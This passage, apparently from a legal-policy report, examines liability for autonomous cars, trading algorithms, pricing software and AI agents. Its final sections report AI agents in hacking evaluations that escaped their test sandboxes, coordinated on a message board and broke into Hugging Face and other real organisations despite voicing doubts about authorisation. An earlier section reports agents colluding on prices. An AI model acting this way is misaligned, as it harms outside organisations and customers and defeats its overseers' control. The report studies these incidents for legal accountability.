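1. *The car must pass a test.* It must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.
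2. *A company takes responsibility for the driving.* This "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer, must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. It must ensure that the car continues to pass the test, including after software updates.
3. *The person in the driving seat gets immunity.* While the car drives itself, this "user-in-charge" cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it runs a red light. The user must still have insurance, stay fit to drive and take over if the car asks. The car has to allow enough time for this, and the immunity ends when that time runs out.
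4. *A licensed operator oversees any car without a user-in-charge.* For a driverless taxi, the operator has to monitor the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.
5. *Regulators enforce these duties.* They can fine the companies, order them to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Giving false safety information or withholding it is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury, and the offence can extend to responsible managers.

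An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, and can refuse to cover an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a critical update.

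This should work well for victims, but its effect on manufacturers is less certain. To recover its money, an insurer must still pay to prove a defect or carelessness. If it decides the claim isn't worth pursuing, car owners pay through their premiums and the manufacturer pays nothing. The fund that Abraham and Rabin proposed for the United States would avoid this by charging manufacturers directly.

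The British scheme would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. A car that needs someone to watch the road fails the test in the first stage, so its driver gets no immunity. The Act partly addresses this problem by making it a crime to market such a car in a way that might confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. The scheme is also largely untested. In June 2025 the government said small trials of driverless taxis and buses could start in spring 2026, but it did not expect to bring the full Act into force until the second half of 2027.

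### California's notices and the freeway ban

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a car for an illegal U-turn and found nobody in the driver's seat. The car belonged to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers could not issue a ticket because the traffic code was written for human drivers, so they contacted the company.

A state law that took effect in July 2026 fills this gap. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine and serves mainly as evidence. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if the notices reveal a dangerous pattern. This seems sensible, because a $200 ticket would not deter Alphabet, and a fault in one car's software is probably present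 in the whole fleet.

The power to restrict a permit had a much larger effect on 11 November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It nevertheless paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

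No one had suffered injury or damage, so no one could sue Waymo for compensation, and liability alone could not have produced this result. California did not have to wait for a freeway crash or prove that Waymo had been careless. This is clear evidence against the narrow claim, but it fits the wide claim because the restriction applied to a company.

### Waymo's safety record

Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune also reports.

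Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. Its own data comes from the crash reports it must file with federal regulators, and the human data comes from police records in the cities where it operates. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards to account for unreported crashes and weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes cases where another driver hit a stationary Waymo.

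The adjustments require judgement, and Waymo has an interest in the result, but plausible changes to the adjustments probably wouldn't eliminate a gap of 82%. A more important limitation is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison.

The figures also provide little evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance, and chance can greatly affect a number that small. Injury rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts no one, such as driving into a closed freeway. In November 2026, the Carscoops article *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reported that one of the two recalls did not yet have a fix.

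The contribution of liability rules to this record is harder to determine. Waymo faces lawsuits, but it also needs permits, and it saw Cruise collapse after losing them. A company planning to run driverless taxis for decades would have commercial reasons to be careful regardless. The record shows that a single company can run a large autonomous service quite safely while being held accountable for it, but it does not show that fear of lawsuits made the service safe.

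### Why one company can answer for a car

Self-driving cars are easier to assess than office agents because driving is a bounded task. A driverless taxi has to reach a destination without hitting anyone or breaking traffic law, usually within an area its operator has mapped. Regulators can compare it with millions of human drivers doing the same job. An office agent might delete files and negotiate a contract on the same day, and no single measure comparable to a crash rate covers both tasks.

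Cars also record what they do. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because Uber's system had stored every classification it made and Uber handed over the data. Cruise's case shows that relying on companies for such records is risky, and that one remedy is to penalise them for incomplete reports. Many AI agents keep logs too, but different companies often hold different parts of them, and no general law requires the companies to give them to a victim.

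Licensing lets regulators stop a company's self-driving cars by withdrawing its permission to operate. Arizona stopped Uber's tests eight days after a crash, and California stopped Cruise 22 days after one, long before any court could have decided a claim. A company can't easily evade such an order, because its driverless taxis carry number plates and are easy to spot on public roads. But most businesses need no permit to start using an AI agent, and people can run some models on their own computers without anyone knowing.

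Compulsory insurance existed long before automated cars, because human drivers can also cause more damage than they can pay for. Insurers had the data to price crashes and a process for paying victims, so British lawmakers could extend a working system to self-driving cars. The clinic whose records were deleted has no such system, and the firm that used the agent may have no insurance that covers the loss.

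Even with these advantages, naming one company as responsible has worked best where that company does all the driving. A Waymo passenger chooses a destination and has nothing to supervise, so there is little reason to blame the passenger for a crash. Vasquez and McGee each had part of the job of driving, and most of the blame went to them. The finance manager who gives an agent a goal, a deadline and an administrator's password is much closer to their position than to the passenger's.

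## Algorithmic trading

Trading firms stopped having people approve each order long before AI agents existed. A person chooses the strategy and a program carries it out, often placing thousands of orders before a human could read the first. Most of these programs are far simpler than today's agents, but regulators, prosecutors and civil courts have already had to deal with their failures.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

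On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked without it.

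In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the switch that formerly turned on Power Peg, so Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had finished. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, but this turned on Power Peg there too.

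Knight had a warning before the market opened. Its own system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders bought or sold at worse prices than they should have, and others at better ones.

### The Market Access Rule

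The SEC relied on the Market Access Rule, so it did not have to decide whether anyone at Knight was to blame for the trades. It had adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. Such a broker must have controls reasonably designed to block mistaken orders and orders that would exceed the firm's capital limits before they reach the market. It must also describe the controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

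Knight had a screen that showed its positions after it had traded, but a person had to watch the screen and remember the limits. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit that no software enforced, and the firm built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

The rule requires no proof that anyone intended the trades or was harmed by them. The SEC called Knight's violations "willful", but in this area of law the word means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. According to the SEC, Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, more than a year before the accident, so the agency could in principle have acted before any money was lost.

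Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls and judged them good enough, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading, and it fixed that problem without looking for similar ones. When a company checks its own compliance with a duty to take precautions, the duty can fail in much the same way as the company's software.

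Knight's penalty, in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, was $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. This is awkward for the narrow claim, because Knight bore most of the damage itself and so already had the financial incentive to be careful that liability is supposed to create. It still didn't double-check eight servers. One firm's lapse doesn't prove that such incentives generally fail, but it shows that even the risk of ruin doesn't always lead a firm to take an easy precaution.

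The rule would be quite easy to adapt to AI agents. A regulator could require the finance manager's firm to limit what the agent may spend or delete, using the kind of barrier Crane wanted, which sits outside the model.

### The Flash Crash

In an earlier crash, on 6 May 2010, US markets fell and recovered within about 36 minutes. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down nearly 1,000 points, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. Knight's losses began with a malfunction inside one firm, but no single program malfunctioned in that way in 2010.

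The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes these findings, which traced the crash to a mutual fund group that wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices. At 2:32 p.m. the group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

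The program's target each minute was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how fast it had to sell. If 100,000 contracts had traded, the target for the next minute would be 9,000. If other programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, the target would rise to 18,000, although no new buyer had appeared.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to each other. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the official report called this a "hot potato" effect. The same fund group had earlier spread a sale of similar size over about five hours.

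Meanwhile, many firms' systems reached their own safety thresholds, which made the firms hold back from trading and left even fewer buyers, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. By 2:45:28, orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At that moment, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

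The trouble lasted longer for individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors who had left instructions to sell if a price fell. The exchanges later cancelled these extreme trades.

### Harm between programs that worked

None of these systems had an obvious defect. The selling program sold at the rate its user had set, the high-frequency programs sold off unwanted contracts, and the safety thresholds protected the firms that had installed them. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and describe how unrelated algorithms can trigger each other until the whole market is affected. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

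The fund group looks careless. James Angel, a finance professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, called the sale "sloppy order execution", and telling the program to stop below a certain price would have taken almost no effort. But an investor who sued for negligence would have struggled, because it is usually hard to recover a purely financial loss from a stranger. The fund group could also have argued that its order would have been harmless without the nervous market and other firms' programs, and those firms could have argued much the same.

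The exchange's pause worked without anyone having to settle this argument. CME Group (2010), which ran the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across the markets, and the SEC soon introduced pauses for individual shares. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses, because a pause gives buyers time to return. The Flash Crash is therefore strong evidence against relying on liability alone, but not against the wide claim, because the duty to pause trading falls on a company that runs a market.

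AI agents will often have no equivalent of the single exchange that handles every E-mini order, because they may interact through email, websites and several cloud providers. Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting data is a similar safeguard, but it protects only Railway's customers.

### Why Sarao's conviction did not settle the cause

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of placing large orders to sell E-minis and using a program to keep moving them so they would not be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling. He did this on the day of the crash, and the futures regulator alleged that his orders contributed to it. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year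 of home confinement.

Newspapers often called Sarao the man who caused the Flash Crash, but he did not plead guilty to causing it. Spoofing means placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it, and prosecutors don't have to show that the market moved. Because Sarao pleaded guilty, no jury heard the evidence about the crash. He had also spoofed on many days when nothing unusual happened, and according to prosecutors, he switched off the program a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point.

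Sarao's orders may have weakened the market slightly. But economists who later examined the trading data did not find that he had caused the crash or could have foreseen it, and they thought the data fitted the original explanation of a large sale in a thin market. The case resembles the scapegoating that Danaher feared the retribution gap could lead to, although Sarao was not innocent. Many firms' lawful programs had combined to do the damage, but prosecutors found one man who had broken a law, and much of the public believed his crime had caused the crash.

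### Finding intent in a program's design

Because Sarao pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to prove his intent. They did have to prove intent to a jury in the trial of Michael Coscia, another futures trader, who made $1.4 million in about ten weeks of 2011. His program offered a few contracts for sale slightly above the market price, then placed large orders to buy at rising prices. This made demand look strong, someone bought the few contracts, and the program cancelled the large orders. It then did the reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and the program repeated it tens of thousands of times.

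Cancelling orders proves little, because high-frequency traders cancel about 98% of theirs for ordinary reasons. The prosecution had to show that Coscia intended, when he placed the large orders, to cancel them. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) explains that the jury could infer this from the software, which cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as any part of one was filled, or once the small order was complete. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

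Consistent with that design, other traders on the Chicago exchange filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. When investigators asked him why the program treated the two sizes so differently, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

So a program's autonomy need not hide its user's intent, and a written design can be better evidence than a human trader's memory. But Coscia's program was evidence of his intent because he had ordered its design. Suppose he had told a learning agent only to make money, and it had found by trial and error that placing large orders and quickly canceling them was profitable. The fill rates might look the same, but they would not show what Coscia intended. The same problem arises under hacking law. A prosecutor would have a better case if Coscia had studied the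 fill rates and kept the agent running.

### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a contract is binding can also depend on what someone knew, as it did after a series of unusual trades on Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2017. Quoine used its own program to supply most of the buy and sell orders on the exchange. It changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then lost access to outside prices. As the exchange began to run out of orders, its system wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best available price.

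The best available price was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the normal price of about 0.04. It came from a trading firm, B2C2, which had written its program to fall back on that price if the market was nearly empty. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the normal price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

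A party can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), no human on either side knew about the trades until afterwards. The trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender. They were *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so he looked to the knowledge of the person who had made B2C2's program work as it did, Maxime Boonen, one of the firm's directors.

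In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed but extended the relevant period. A court should consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew from when the program was written until the contract was made. Otherwise someone could discover that their program was exploiting other people's errors, leave it running, and rely on having written it innocently.

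Boonen had included the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not foreseen the forced purchases or set out to profit from anyone's mistake. The majority therefore held that the trades were binding. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. Any human trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen evidently did, because he emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. In Mance's view, a firm that learns of such a mistake before anyone else has relied on the trade should not be able to keep the profit.

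For AI agents, the programmer test may almost always favour the company. A model's developer doesn't have a particular trade in mind, and the same request can produce different actions on different days. The trial judge left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count then. Mance's approach seems more useful here because it depends on what people do once they find out, and doesn't require a court to work out what the program or its programmer had in mind when the trade took place. The drawback is that traders would be less sure that a completed trade was final.

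### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin, but companies that use learning algorithms can overcharge customers without anyone having chosen the price or the strategy behind it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers. Each used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation, usually picks the price with the best record, and sometimes tries another at random. Each seller could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. The algorithms were not instructed to cooperate and could not communicate.

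The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level of a monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If competition would earn a seller $100 and a shared monopoly $200, a seller that earned $185 would score 85%. That was roughly the average score in the main version of the experiment. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

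High prices alone might just mean that the algorithms had learned badly, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both gradually returned to the high prices over the next several rounds, so the first cut was unprofitable. Cartels of human sellers deter price cuts in the same way, but here no one had agreed to anything.

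The algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on their strategies, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Real markets also change more than the simulated one did, and sellers may use different software. These are good reasons to doubt that shops would reach the same result by accident. However, a company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, and a trading program can complete 850,000 rounds very quickly.

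### Evidence from German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses unusually detailed data from German petrol stations, which have to report price changes to the authorities almost immediately. Pricing software had become widely available in Germany by 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

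A 2020 working paper found that profit margins at gas stations with local competitors rose by about 9% on average after the stations apparently adopted pricing software. Stations without local competitors saw no such increase. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear.

Better price-setting alone does not easily explain this pattern, since it should have helped the stations without competitors too. The delay also suggests the algorithms were learning. But the researchers had to infer who was using the software and could not see how it worked, so the high margins might have come from simple rules that a programmer wrote, or from stations buying similar software.

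### AI traders and language models

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which traders had private information about an asset's value. When such traders compete, they trade aggressively on their information, which moves the price and uses up the profit. If they all hold back, they can all earn more. The simulated traders used Q-learning and learned to hold back without communicating.

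The algorithms did so in two ways. In some markets, each algorithm traded cautiously until the price suggested that another had stopped doing so, and then traded aggressively, much like the sellers in the earlier simulations. In noisier markets, algorithms that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped making such trades. Because they all learned in the same biased way, all became too cautious. The second way involves no threat or punishment, so it looks even less like an agreement. Other investors still lose, because prices become less informative.

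Large language models may need far less practice to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed the agents in plain language to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents soon charged well above the competitive price. Reminding them that lower prices usually bring more sales reduced their prices, though not to the competitive level. A harmless-looking sentence in a company's instructions could therefore cost its customers money.

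Agents that can write to each other may also collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balances. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals. Such messages would at least be evidence that a competition authority could find.

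### Why competition law may not reach them

American law forbids a "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade. European Union law forbids agreements and "concerted practices", a term for knowing cooperation that falls short of an agreement. Neither normally forbids a company to watch its rivals and decide by itself not to cut prices. The practical reason is that a court can order companies to stop meeting but can hardly order them to ignore public prices.

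The rule that illegal price-fixing requires an agreement did limited harm while people set prices, because sellers find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other, especially when there are more than two or three of them. If algorithms make this easy, customers may pay cartel prices and have nobody to sue. The companies might not know their algorithms are doing this, and a narrow search for a human agreement would find none.

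Competition law reaches people who use an algorithm to carry out their own price-fixing agreement. In 2015 an American who sold posters online pleaded guilty to fixing prices with rivals through pricing software. Liability is less clear when competitors share software but have not clearly agreed to fix prices. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave its software confidential data, which the software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of such data. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from a common supplier, because the claimants no longer argued that the hotels had pooled confidential information through it.

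In 2025, California banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring others to follow the algorithm's recommended prices. The law also made it easier to start lawsuits over these practices. It would not obviously help customers of two companies whose separate algorithms had learned to keep prices high.

The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed a more direct solution, a ban on pricing algorithms that sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. A court can test how an algorithm responds to many hypothetical price cuts, which it can't do with a human manager. A company would be liable for using a banned algorithm even if it had made no agreement with its rivals. Like the Market Access Rule, the ban would regulate what the program can do and would not require a guilty mind.

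The test would have to separate punishment from ordinary competition. A shop that matches a rival's price cut usually benefits its customers, and when an algorithm does the same, it might be either competition or punishment. The test would also miss the biased traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, because they kept profits high without punishing anyone.

Online marketplaces could make collusion less profitable by showing customers more offers from sellers who cut their prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) found in simulations that this could lower prices even when sellers used learning algorithms, because a seller that undercut the others gained more customers. A regulator could require such a design without finding anyone at fault. However, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may prefer high prices,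 and many goods are sold outside marketplaces.

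## Criminal charges when no person intended the crime

Competition law usually requires an agreement between people, and hacking law requires a person who meant to break in. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that AI agents are now testing this assumption of human intent. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. There is no public evidence that an employee told the models to do so in any of these cases.

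### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the main account of the largest case. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into software inside a sealed-off environment and retrieve a hidden code. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI used weaker safeguards than it uses in the versions for customers.

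OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on the unsolved tasks rarely gave up. They found ways to reach the internet, left messages for one another and began looking for answers on other companies' computers. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which held data related to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

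Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that about 1,200 of them joined the message board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* adds that the models also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other public services. The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had the hidden code, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

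On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. It then locked away the main model, which it had never meant to release, paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold.

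There had been earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over an internal service, and on 4 July their activity took it down. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI maintains that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Its investigation also found that training may have reinforced the habit of probing for weaknesses, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights.

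### Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, the earliest in April. The two organisations Anthropic contacted first had not noticed the break-ins, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

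In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was in fact live, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
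- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. It had considered that the internet might be real, then talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model compromised one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Meta followed on 5 August, announcing that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an organisation, which it did not name, after what Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) describes as an error by Meta's testing partner. The partner was again Irregular, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), which asked Meta whether anyone had watched the tests as they ran and who had approved the weaker safeguards. A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos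 5 in its own test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

The list had grown by the end of September. At the Senate hearing on the 30th, Hawley cited attacks on the US Departments of Commerce and Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government and several companies and universities, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

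### The hacking offence, element by element

The most widely used offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Most of the elements are easy to prove when the offence is applied to Hugging Face.

| What a prosecutor must prove | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Access to a "protected computer", which covers almost any server on the internet | Clear from the logs |
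| No authorisation | Clear: Hugging Face had not agreed, and one agent's written reasoning called the attack "arguably unauthorized" |
| Information obtained | Clear: the agents copied private data and credentials |
| A person who accessed the computer intentionally | No sign that anyone at OpenAI knew of the access until it was over |

Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. OpenAI's staff learned those facts more than a week after the first break-in.

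The Act's other main offences don't apply here either, because one requires an intent to defraud and another requires a person to knowingly send harmful code and cause damage on purpose. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubts that amending the Act would help much, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

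The Act works much better when a company knows what its agent is doing. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's site for its users. Perplexity kept the agent running after Amazon formally told it to stop, and worked around the technical blocks. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a federal judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court has suspended the order while it considers the case. Michael Coscia was convicted of spoofing on a similar basis, since he had ordered the design that gave his trading program its purpose. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack on Hugging Face or been asked to call one off.

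The victim's civil claim is also weaker when no person intended the access, because the victim can sue only over a violation of the Act, and a violation requires that intent. The Act lets a victim sue for its losses, including the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion, which is the kind of financial loss Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law leaves uncovered.

### "AI agent" and "OpenAI employee"

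Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout any long report on the OpenAI intrusion, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

He is right about OpenAI's case. The agents' written reasoning includes doubts about whether the attack was allowed, followed by decisions to continue. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it took as permission. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. If human employees had written these notes, a jury would have little trouble finding intent.

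The substitution is less damning for Anthropic. A human security tester who was told that everything on the network was simulated, then attacked a real company by mistake, would have a good defence until the mistake became obvious. Of the three models, only Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and even then it sometimes reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

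Under a rule that the Supreme Court accepted in 1909, a company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if managers had forbidden the conduct. So if 700 employees had attacked Hugging Face to do well on a company project, as in the thought experiment, prosecutors could have charged OpenAI without showing that any executive knew about the attack.

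The rule attributes an employee's guilt to the company, so it doesn't work for AI agents, which have no guilt to attribute. As with vicarious liability for civil wrongs, a legislature could close this gap by attributing the agent's conduct and apparent purpose to the company. Prosecutors could then convict a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, as they already can when the offender is an employee, although they often choose not to.

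### Adding up what a company knew

Another way to hold a company criminally liable is to combine what different employees knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report it. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew the reporting rules. The appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew.

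The doctrine fits what happened at OpenAI in early summer quite well. One team knew in May that an agent had reached the internet. By early July, the security team knew that agents had taken administrator rights on an internal service. The staff who ran the hacking test knew that it was meant to make models break into things and that they were running it with weaker safeguards. If a court combined what these groups knew, it could find that the company knew its agents might get out and attack someone.

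A court could not find that the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody there knew until 20 July. Courts have also been more willing to combine employees' knowledge than their intentions. If several employees each knew part of a risk, a court may find that the company knew the whole risk, but not that it intended the harm.

### Recklessness

Recklessness seems the natural basis for a charge, since it doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm, and the Act has an offence that mentions it. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's client alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), argues that a company could be charged with that offence for removing safeguards from a model that can hack and then leaving it with a connection to outside networks.

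The wording of the offence is a serious obstacle to prosecution. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor therefore need only prove recklessness about the damage, but must still prove that someone intended the access.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove the obstacle, because both involve deliberate acts. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread through university and military computers. It did far more harm than he had expected, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, a judge let a driver sue Porsche over a remote software update that the company had sent on purpose and that had allegedly damaged his car.

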